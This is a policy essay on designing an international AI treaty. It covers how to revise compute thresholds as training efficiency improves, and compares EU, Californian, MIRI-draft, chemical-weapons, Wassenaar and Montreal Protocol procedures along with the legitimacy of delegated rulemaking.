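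Disputes about scope would also be harder to settle than for chemicals, because AI methods have no equivalent of a chemical formula. A laboratory can identify a gas by its formula, and the Montreal Protocol's definition covers isomers, which contain the same atoms in a different arrangement. Suppose an AI treaty limits "training runs", and a developer finishes a run just below the threshold, then spends months improving the model through trial and error on difficult tasks. Some governments would say that counting the later work only clarifies the rule, while others would say that it extends the treaty. They could have the same argument about a small model that learns from a large model's answers.

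The treaty could prevent some of these disputes with a broad definition that counts all computation used to improve a model, whatever the method. But a definition that covered every future technique would be so vague that parliaments would not know what they were ratifying. In the remaining cases, the expert commission could advise within 30 days whether a method falls under an existing category, and the governing body could decide by the same majority it needs for adjustments.

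The obvious groups for a double majority on AI are states that host frontier labs and states that do not. If only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. With five host states, three could outvote the other two, and the United States might refuse to join on those terms. Getting both the United States and China into the treaty would probably require giving each a veto, which would be less harmful if it covered only adjustments that restrict what labs may do. Improvements to test methods could pass by an ordinary two-thirds vote.

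The treaty could also schedule harder tests in an AI annex and require a large majority to cancel them, so that delay would favour safety. The original Montreal Protocol similarly scheduled a 50% cut in CFCs that would apply unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise (1987 text, EUR-Lex).

Binding votes could also be faster than tacit acceptance. Removing the two-month objection period would cut the timetable for an AI annex from six months to four. The governing body would have to meet at least every quarter, and the agency would have to notify members on the day of the vote.

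Adding new categories of technology would still require ratification. AI time horizons would double more than seven times in the 26 months the Kigali Amendment took to go from adoption to entry into force. The treaty could let the governing body apply basic reporting duties to a new category for up to two years while states decided whether to ratify. If too few did, the duties would lapse. Governments would probably accept provisional reporting more readily than provisional inspections, and the agency would at least learn who was using the new technology.

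## Updating compute thresholds and controlled-technology lists

Members can change a compute threshold quickly by binding vote, but they first have to notice that it is out of date and agree whether to raise or lower it. Both are hard because nobody knows precisely how fast AI training is becoming more efficient.

### Why a fixed number ages

Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes C₀ operations to train today, and better algorithms and data divide that figure by a every year. After t years, the same ability takes

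C(t) = C₀ / a^t

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of about 10 for *a*, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. If *a* is 10, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a year and 10^24 in two. The table applies the formula to four published estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed in two years for what takes 10^26 FLOP today | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
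|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | 2.3 × 10^25 | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4.7 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 10^24 | 2 years |
| MIRI's high estimate | 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). They estimated that developers could match an earlier model with half the computation after 8.4 months, though the true figure could plausibly be as short as 4.5 months or as long as 14.3. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It tracks how fast the smallest amount of computation used to reach each level of ability fell. Epoch AI warns that such trend lines often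 rest on a handful of models and have occasionally produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold improvement a year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the source of the lowest estimate, attributes 88% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as training runs get larger. In one of its comparisons, described by Epoch AI, a modern design needed 6.3 times less computation than an older one at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this holds for frontier models, small developers gain less than the table suggests, and a low threshold goes out of date more slowly than a high one. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the study extrapolates to 10^23.

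Better training data may also explain much of the progress, and small developers can benefit from it. Distillation, for example, trains a small model on a larger model's output. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with about 3% of the computation. A threshold that counts only the small model's training would miss most of the computation used to produce it.

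### Up or down

Greater efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a limit on training has to come down once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Belfield, by contrast, expects the threshold to rise with the frontier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A threshold that rose at that pace would go from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 in two years. One lowered to keep covering equally dangerous models would, by Epoch AI's best guess, fall to 10^24 over the same period, 2,500 times lower than the first.

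The disagreement is about whether the threshold should rise with the largest training runs or stay at the level of compute where models become dangerous. Raising it with the largest runs keeps the agency's workload manageable, but ends scrutiny of models that may be as dangerous as they were the year before. Basing it on danger eventually brings in hundreds of developers. An AI treaty could use both thresholds. Developers would have to report any run above the lower one and do a short screening test, and the agency's staff would fully evaluate models above the higher one. They would also fully evaluate any model that did badly in screening, whatever its size.

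Existing proposals disagree on where to set the compute threshold and how often to revise it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP in proposed treaties. At a tenfold gain a year, that range covers four years of progress. One proposal would have states meet at least once a year, while the researchers Heim and Koessler suggest revising the threshold as often as every couple of months.

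### Computation that escapes the count

A broad definition of training can cover fine-tuning and other later changes to a model's weights. But developers can also make a finished model noticeably more capable by letting it work longer on each question, which uses more computation. A training threshold doesn't cover this because the weights don't change.

Adding this running computation to the count would be difficult because developers do not know before release how long customers will run a model. Barnett also notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would have to watch far more places. Extremely long runs may still need a large data centre, which the agency would already be monitoring. A more practical approach is to keep the threshold based on training computation and require evaluators to test each model with as much running time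 as a well-funded attacker could afford, repeating the test when running costs fall.

### Revision clauses in Europe and California

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and such models are subject to extra duties. The Act's preamble counts compute used for fine-tuning and for producing synthetic training data toward this total. *Article 51, EU AI Act* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware.

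The Commission would do this by delegated act, which lets it change specified parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The European Commission's *Article 97* says the power lasts for renewable five-year periods and can be revoked by Parliament or the Council. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before adopting a change. According to *Chapter XI* of the Act, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The change can take effect earlier if both say they won't object.

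These periods are short, but they begin only when the Commission acts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) describes the threshold as static and notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it. The paper cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Legislators revised the Act three months later. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the revision postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months but rolled back nothing already in force. The Commission kept its power to change the threshold but still has no deadline for considering a change.

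An outdated compute threshold does less damage in the EU than in a treaty that relied on computation alone, because the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities are equivalent, including after an alert from the scientific panel.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the Act's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency revise the threshold, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

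The best feature of California's law, an annual deadline for reviewing the threshold, would work well with the best feature of the EU's, a delegated power to change the threshold within months.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed treaty text on the subject is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, and their aim is to halt progress towards AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft therefore sets much lower limits than the EU or California does:

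| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

In the middle band, the developer must submit an estimate of the computation and give the agreement's technical body supervised access to all its code and data. At least one American and one Chinese inspector check the plan at the training site and must approve it in writing before the run starts. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

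The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. That limit follows from the thresholds, because 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster therefore could not easily complete a prohibited run.

If training became ten times more efficient in a year, a cluster of two chips could do roughly what 16 had done before. Scher and colleagues use a lower rate, threefold a year, and conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They propose restricting research that makes training more efficient. The thresholds would then go out of date more slowly, but this restriction would be the hardest part of the plan to verify, since two or three people can work on an algorithm without a data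 centre.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of the technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. Such a change would last thirty days and then need the Council's approval. The Council could also amend the treaty by consensus, without a vote by the other parties.

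### When one member vetoes

Suppose the technical body tests a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and finds that it can do much of the work of an AI researcher. The head cuts the upper limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day. One Council member agrees but the other refuses, so the limit returns to 10^24 on the thirty-first day. A lab with 10,000 H100s could then complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about three days, at the speed assumed earlier for the agency's own computing.

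As a second safeguard, the draft still requires written approval from both countries' inspectors for a run of that size, so the member that wanted the lower limit can refuse each declared run. A veto over the limit therefore achieves little in this band. The danger is that each side will retaliate by refusing the other's runs, including harmless ones.

The veto matters much more for small runs and small clusters, which no inspector has to approve. If the head cut the cluster limit from 16 chips to four and one member vetoed the change, owners of eight-chip clusters would again be free of monitoring, and the other member could do nothing about it under this procedure. A 30-day emergency cut would also probably lapse before most owners had complied, since the draft gives states 120 days to find and consolidate their clusters when the agreement starts.

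The text also leaves open whether a member could use its general veto to end an emergency change before the thirty days are up, and whether the head could reissue the same change on day 31. A real treaty would have to settle both questions, since lawyers for the two governments would otherwise answer them in opposite ways.

The agreement could weaken with time even if neither member wanted to change anything. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI models, but their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the more chips the country behind has, and the faster it could catch up by cheating. It would need 12 months at the start, but only 5.7 after two years. Each side would then have less warning, so it would have to spend more on monitoring to deter the other.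 In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

These dates depend on assumed values for what each country gains and loses, so they are not forecasts. They do suggest that MIRI's review conferences, held every three years, are too far apart. The draft's power to limit chip production might do more, because it would slow the growth that causes the problem in Gan's model.

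### How states listed the Novichok agents

Governments have more experience updating lists of dangerous chemicals and equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex with three lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what the OPCW may inspect. Under Article XV, a state can propose a technical change to the schedules without a formal amendment. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved, and it normally takes effect for every party 180 days after the OPCW gives notice. The procedure takes about a year if everyone uses all the time allowed.

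States first used it to add chemicals to the schedules after the attack in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. The attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-developed nerve agents that the schedules did not then include. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons recommended the change in January 2019. Russia, which had made its own proposal, objected within the 90 days allowed. Under the convention, an objection sends the matter to the annual conference of all the parties, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it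 can't reach consensus. In November 2019 the conference adopted both the joint proposal and a revised version of Russia's by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Novichok attack in Salisbury and almost 20 months after the first proposal. Without the objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect about eight months earlier.

The delay was tolerable because using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal. The convention prohibits any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not, and the schedules only add declaration and inspection requirements. An AI treaty should work the same way. It could require states to prevent the release of any model that gives serious help with a mass-casualty attack, however little computation its training took. An outdated threshold would then weaken detection but would not make releasing such a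 model legal.

### Wassenaar's consensus rule

The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, is a group of 42 countries that agree on common lists of weapons and sensitive civilian technology and then control exports under their own laws. Its lists contain many performance limits. Members have repeatedly raised the speed above which they control computer exports, because ordinary machines kept reaching the old limit.

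Members normally agree on changes at a meeting each December, and every change needs consensus among all members, including Russia. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, members have agreed on some technical revisions but not on controls for several important new technologies, including quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment. In September 2024 the United States introduced such controls outside the group, in coordination with countries that had adopted similar ones, and the EU added comparable items to its list in 2025.

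So the lists got longer, but countries outside the coordinated group had no common standard to follow. Countries can coordinate export controls without the objector because a few of them make most of the equipment and can refuse to sell it. This approach would work less well for AI if the objector hosted a frontier lab.

In the OPCW, a single Russian objection led to a conference that could vote, while in Wassenaar one could stop a proposal indefinitely.

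The chemical schedules and the Wassenaar lists name what is restricted, so they don't cover anything new until members add it. MIRI's list names approved training techniques, so a new technique is forbidden in monitored runs until the technical body approves it. Delay then hurts the labs rather than the public, and labs would press for quick decisions. That incentive is useful for the few techniques that could defeat inspections, such as training spread across many small clusters. Requiring approval for every new method would stop a great deal of harmless work while a small staff went through the queue.

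### The delays compared

The table converts each delay into doublings of the time horizon at METR's current rate of one every 3.6 months.

| Procedure | Period measured | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Adoption to end of objection period | 3–6 | 1–2 |
| Chemical schedules, at the treaty's time limits | Proposal to effect, no objection | 12 | 3 |
| Montreal Protocol's 2007 HCFC adjustment | Deadline for proposals to effect | 14 | 4 |
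| Novichok listing | First proposal to effect | 20 | 5–6 |
| Novichok listing | Salisbury attack to effect | 27 | 7–8 |
| ICAO's space weather amendment | First expert review to application | 36 | 10 |
| MIRI draft's review conferences | One conference to the next | 36 | 10 |
| Wassenaar proposal under objection | Proposal to effect | No limit | No limit |

The conversion is only illustrative. The procedures start at different points, and the EU figure leaves out all the preparation. The eight doublings did not harm the OPCW's work, because the chemicals in a nerve agent do not improve during negotiations. A doubling of the time horizon also does not mean that a compute threshold is wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, which means it halves every 3.6 months. The similarity to the time horizon's doubling time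 is a coincidence, since the two rates measure different things, and the true rate of decline could be much slower or faster.

The table is more useful for comparing the procedures with one another. Most of the long delays occur because the first step has no deadline or because nobody can quickly overrule an objection. A treaty can address both problems in its text.

### A model clause

Estimates of how quickly training is becoming more efficient are too uncertain to support a formula that lowers the threshold automatically. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's interval would put the threshold after one year anywhere between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Labs and governments would argue about the formula's inputs instead of the threshold. It is better to let the evidence trigger a decision and have people who can weigh that evidence choose the number.

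The clause below is for the lower of the two thresholds proposed earlier. Developers must report any run above this threshold and do a screening test. Annex B would list the dangerous abilities that concern the treaty's members.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A review starts when the secretariat estimates that the computation needed for an ability in Annex B has fallen to a third of its level when the threshold was last set, or when a model trained below the threshold shows such an ability. |
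| Proposer | The expert commission proposes a threshold within 30 days. If it does not, the head of the secretariat proposes one immediately. |
| Deadline | The governing body votes within 60 days of the proposal. |
| Default | If it does not vote in time, the proposal is adopted. An adopted threshold applies after 30 days. If the governing body rejects the proposal, it publishes its reasons, the current threshold stays, and a new review starts within six months. |
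| Urgent change | The head of the secretariat may apply a proposed threshold at once, for up to 120 days, while the governing body considers it. |
| Limits | No change may exceed a factor of ten or take the threshold outside the range from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. |
| Expiry | Every threshold expires after a year. The expert commission proposes a replacement 120 days earlier, under the same deadlines and default. If members reject it, the current threshold continues for six months while a new review takes place. |

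At Epoch AI's best guess, the evidence would trigger a review about every six months. The ordinary procedure takes 120 days, and the computation needed for a given ability would fall by about half in that time. The commission should therefore propose a threshold suited to the date when it will take effect. An urgent change also lasts 120 days, so it would stay in force until members had voted, whereas under MIRI's thirty-day rule it could lapse first.

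Governments would resist the default most because it treats silence as consent, although they could still object. If the United States and China insisted on a veto, they would have to use it within the 60 days and give reasons in public. A determined government could still block every proposal, but not by postponing the vote. The commission might misuse its position by proposing very low thresholds and hoping that nobody would object, so the clause limits the size of each change.

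The range would not last forever. If training became ten times more efficient every year, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in two years, and lowering it further would require ratification. Ratifying the Montreal Protocol's early amendments took about two years, so states would have to start work on the next range almost as soon as the treaty took effect. After four years, the threshold would reach 10^22 FLOP, which 16 chips can perform in a week. Barnett expects that if efficiency keeps improving, control through compute will eventually become infeasible, for example once a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model. Before then, the agency would have to develop rules based on what a model can do.

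## Keeping delegated rulemaking legitimate

Under the clause proposed above, a threshold set by an expert commission becomes binding if governments do not vote on it within 60 days. Suppose a Brazilian company then has to report a training run. Brazil's congress never saw the threshold, and Brazil's delegate may have opposed it. The people who set it work for an agency abroad, and Brazilian voters cannot dismiss them. A new Brazilian government could repeal a national law it disliked, but it might have to leave the whole treaty to escape this rule. A faster procedure also gives outsiders less time to notice a mistake.

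This objection combines complaints about consent, democratic control, equality between states and the lack of legal review. These complaints need different remedies. For example, a vote in every parliament would help with the first two, but not with the inequality facing a poor country that would lose too much by staying out of the treaty.

### Consent and democratic control

Under the traditional view of international law, a rule binds a state only if the state has accepted it. Delegated rulemaking stretches this idea because the state accepts a procedure rather than each resulting rule. Jutta Brunnée, an international lawyer who has studied the meetings of parties to environmental treaties, contrasts the traditional view with one in which law also develops through continuing interaction between states. Under the second view, a decision that governments have argued over and repeatedly applied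 can have authority without ratification. This view fits the Montreal Protocol, whose parties had worked with the same expert panels for years. It would offer less support to a new AI agency that pushed through a disputed rule in its first year.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane go further and reject state consent as the test of legitimacy. They define legitimacy as the right to rule, which means that people have reasons to follow an institution's rules even when they dislike a particular one. Many governments abuse their own citizens, so their consent can't make an institution legitimate. The consent of democracies counts for more, and an institution without it is presumably illegitimate. But a weak democracy may join only because staying out would do it too much harm, and voters' influence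 weakens with each step from parliament to minister to delegate to official. Worldwide elections can't solve this because the political conditions for them don't exist.

Under their own standard, an institution must not persistently violate basic human rights, must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and must broadly follow its own procedures and goals. Outsiders can rarely check all this directly, so the institution must also publish usable information, justify its controversial policies and let critics challenge even its aims.

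The second part counts against slow procedures. An agency provides little benefit if its tests miss what current models can do, even if many parliaments approved those tests. The demand for openness is harder to meet, because publishing some of the evidence would help other developers or attackers. The security-cleared group of delegates proposed earlier could read that evidence, but everyone else would have to trust the group.

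### Review of the agency's decisions

*The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) argues that many international bodies do much the same work as national regulators and should therefore have similar duties to hear the people affected, give reasons and accept review. In 2005 few did all of this, and giving reasons for new rules was not a general practice. The Basel Committee, in which central banks agree on capital rules for banks, was an exception. It posted drafts online, invited comments and explained its revisions. The UN Security Council had no independent body to review its sanctions, though in 2009 it created an ombudsperson for people on its al-Qaida list.

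An AI agency would have a practical reason to set up its own review panel. International organisations are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts. In a 1999 case about the European Space Agency, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that immunity but took into account whether the complainants had other remedies, so an agency that offered no remedy would give courts a reason to intervene.

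Governments, unlike voters, can sometimes remove an agency's head, but this power is not always a safeguard. In 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, after confrontations with the United States over inspections. Kingsbury and colleagues note that an international tribunal later upheld parts of Bustani's complaint. The AI agency's head should have a fixed term, and members should have to prove misconduct to end it early.

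### The methyl bromide case

A 1997 adjustment to the Montreal Protocol ended the use of the pesticide methyl bromide in rich countries by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approved. The parties later allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which up to 7,659 tonnes could be new production. Countries were supposed to take existing stocks into account. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amounts, although American stocks were apparently at least as large as the whole allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for violating the parties' decisions.

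The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the group in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). It held that the decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The judges reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress might have given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's approval. They avoided that constitutional problem by treating the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce through negotiation. By comparison, they reasoned, if the members of a fuel-saving treaty later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think the agreement had changed American traffic law.

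The ruling is narrow. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments, and both sides accepted that the decisions on exemptions were not adjustments. If Congress defined an AI treaty similarly, a new compute threshold would have a stronger claim to be enforceable than the exemptions had. The court did not decide whether the Constitution allows this. Its constitutional remarks were not binding, according to a law journal's note on the case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017). One judge added that the case left open whether American courts must follow an international tribunal's judgments when a treaty commits the country to accept them. That question would matter if the agency's review panel could issue binding rulings.

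Congress was cautious too. After the 1997 adjustment, it told the EPA to follow the methyl bromide schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and no stricter one. The EPA could not have used that provision to apply a later, tighter schedule. If Congress tied an AI annex to a fixed date in the same way, the agency's later votes, however quick, would not change what American labs had to do.

### The 2024 health amendments

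The International Health Regulations are the World Health Organization's (WHO) rules on preparing for and reporting outbreaks. States amend them by tacit acceptance, meaning that an amendment binds every state that does not opt out by a deadline. States adopted a large set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, and the WHO formally notified them on 19 September. They then had ten months to refuse, and the amendments took effect a year after the notice.

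The United States rejected the whole set of amendments on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline. It had started the revision with a package of proposals in 2022 but had a new government by 2025. In a joint statement published by HHS, the US health department, two cabinet secretaries objected to vague wording and too little public input. They wanted Americans to make health policy, "not unelected global actors". They also pointed out that the amendments would have bound the United States even after it left the WHO. The United States left on 22 January 2026, according to HHS's *Termination of U.S. Membership in the World Health Organization* (2026).

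Some of the criticism was wrong. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claimed that the WHO would be able to order global lockdowns. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* explains that the WHO's emergency recommendations remain non-binding. But critics were right that silence would have bound the United States, and an AI agency should expect the same complaint.

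Ten other countries rejected the amendments. Argentina, Israel and Italy seem to have had political reasons, like the United States. The other seven, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, needed parliamentary approval first and planned to withdraw their rejections once they had it. Germany's cabinet adopted the necessary bill only three days before the deadline. According to a statement to the UK Parliament, Britain finished its review in time and accepted all the amendments.

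In 2022, states had cut the period for refusing amendments from 18 months to ten, which may have caused some of these temporary rejections. If several well-staffed democracies could not get one set of amendments through parliament in ten months, they could not approve every new AI test in two months. Parliaments would have to control the agency by limiting its power in advance and later deciding whether to renew that power.

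### Safeguards and the time they take

Under the threshold clause, a new threshold applies 120 days after a review starts. The table estimates how much time each safeguard would add if the treaty set short deadlines. Where there is a close real example, the table includes it, and these examples took longer than the estimates.

| Safeguard | Complaint it addresses | Added delay | Slower example |
|---|---|---|---|
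| Limits that parliaments approve in advance | Consent | None within the limits | 19–27 months for early Montreal amendments to enter into force |
| Published reasons | Democratic control | Up to 2 weeks | |
| Public comment | Democratic control, equality | None if it uses 30 of the 60 days before the vote | 4 months from the EPA's proposal to its final rule |
| Expiry dates | Consent over time | None if the review starts early | |
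| Review by an independent panel | Legal review | None if the rule stays in force; 2 months if not | 20 months from the EPA's rule to the judgment |
| Right to object | Consent | 2 months | 10 months for the health amendments |

If the agency used the slower periods for comments, objections and court review, one after another, these safeguards would add 34 months and bring the whole process to 38 months. At METR's current rate, AI time horizons would double more than ten times in that period. With the short deadlines, and with objections and panel review running at the same time, the safeguards would add about two and a half months. If the agency also left out the objection period and kept rules in force during review, they would add two weeks.

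Limits approved in advance are the best answer to the complaint about consent, but not a permanent one, because voters in 2040 will not have chosen the parliament that ratified the treaty. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states could periodically reaffirm such treaties. The agency's power to change numbers in the rules could lapse after five years unless two-thirds of members voted to renew it. Members could get a year's notice of the vote so that parliaments had time to instruct their governments. If renewal failed, the existing rules should stay in place, because otherwise opponents could abolish them just by waiting for the power to lapse.

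**Comments and reasons** work best together, so the agency should have to answer the main arguments it receives, including those it rejects. It should not count submissions, because a lab can pay for hundreds of pages and anyone can now generate thousands of letters with AI. National parliaments could use the same 30 days to question their ministers before the vote.

The review panel should check whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed its procedure and had evidence for its conclusion. It should not choose a different threshold, since that would only move the decision to another group of unelected people. It would need a firm deadline to avoid delays like that of the American court, which ruled on the EPA's exemptions for 2005 eight months after the year had ended. The panel could suspend a rule for a company facing serious and irreversible harm, as long as this would not leave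 a dangerous model untested.

**A right to object** takes the most time and, if each state can opt out, weakens the rule most. For test methods, it would be enough to let a fifth of the members demand a second vote within 30 days while the new method stays in use.

### Where a technical question becomes political

Limits and panels depend on people being able to tell a technical update from a political choice. The methyl bromide case shows roughly where the line falls. The environmental group's expert predicted more than ten deaths and 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers from the new production. The industry's expert put one person's lifetime risk of such a cancer at 1 in 200,000, and the EPA's expert put it at 1 in 129,000. More research could narrow that gap but could not settle whether the crops grown with the pesticide were worth the cancers.

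Governments would face a similar choice over an acceptable level of AI risk. Let *p* be the probability that releasing a model leads to a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *D* the cost of delaying the model until it is safe. Delay is worthwhile on average if

p × L > D, or p > D / L

Suppose the agency's evaluators put *p* at 0.5%. A government that considers the catastrophe 100 times as bad as the delay would delay the release only if *p* were above 1%, so it would allow it. One that considers the catastrophe 1,000 times as bad would delay the release if *p* were above 0.1%, so it would delay the same model. Both governments accept the evaluators' estimate but disagree about how to weigh lives, profits and useful products, and expertise in machine learning doesn't give anyone special authority on that question.

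The governing body should therefore choose the acceptable risk by an open vote, and the expert commission should design tests to match it. In practice the two jobs overlap. Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented attack precisely, so the treaty might instead forbid releasing a model that gives a novice "serious help" with a biological weapon. The experts would then have to decide how much help is serious. If they raised the threshold from 20% of test tasks to 40%, they could be correcting for easier tasks or accepting more danger. They should have to say which, and governments should decide whether to accept more danger. Making that choice through a fast technical procedure will not keep it hidden for long, as the fight over shipping's carbon price showed.

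### States without frontier labs

Most countries would share the danger from a model without earning anything from its sale, so some may want stricter limits than the United States or China. Others may lose more from delay, for example if they have few doctors and a new model could help nurses diagnose patients. Neither the labs nor their host governments can weigh the danger against the harm of delay for these countries.

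Developing countries might make demands like those they made over the health regulations, where they wanted fairer access to medicines and a new fund. They got a commitment to equity, a mechanism to coordinate existing money and heavily qualified duties for other governments. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, still called the rejections of the amendments misguided. This is one organisation's view, and it concerns health rather than AI, but it suggests that a common rule can be worth having even after others have weakened it. Developing countries also want more influence over the UN's AI panel, which suggests that they would not simply trust an independent commission either.

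Giving each of these states a veto would be a poor way to protect them. Buchanan and Keohane point out that weak states are the majority in international bodies and generally have less to fear from powerful states inside those bodies than outside them. The MIRI draft would give weak states no say over amendments, while a simple majority vote would let them impose burdens they did not share. Requiring separate majorities of host states and other states would protect both groups, but it would also make new limits on labs harder to pass.

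A government gains little from a vote on a proposal it cannot assess. Many governments already do not respond to ICAO's consultations, and a small ministry would struggle to comment on an AI test within 30 days. The agency could pay for regional teams of advisers who answer to those governments, and publish an estimate of the effects on countries without labs with each proposal. States without labs should also hold at least half the seats in the cleared group that reads confidential evidence. Otherwise they would vote on rules whose justification only the host governments had seen.
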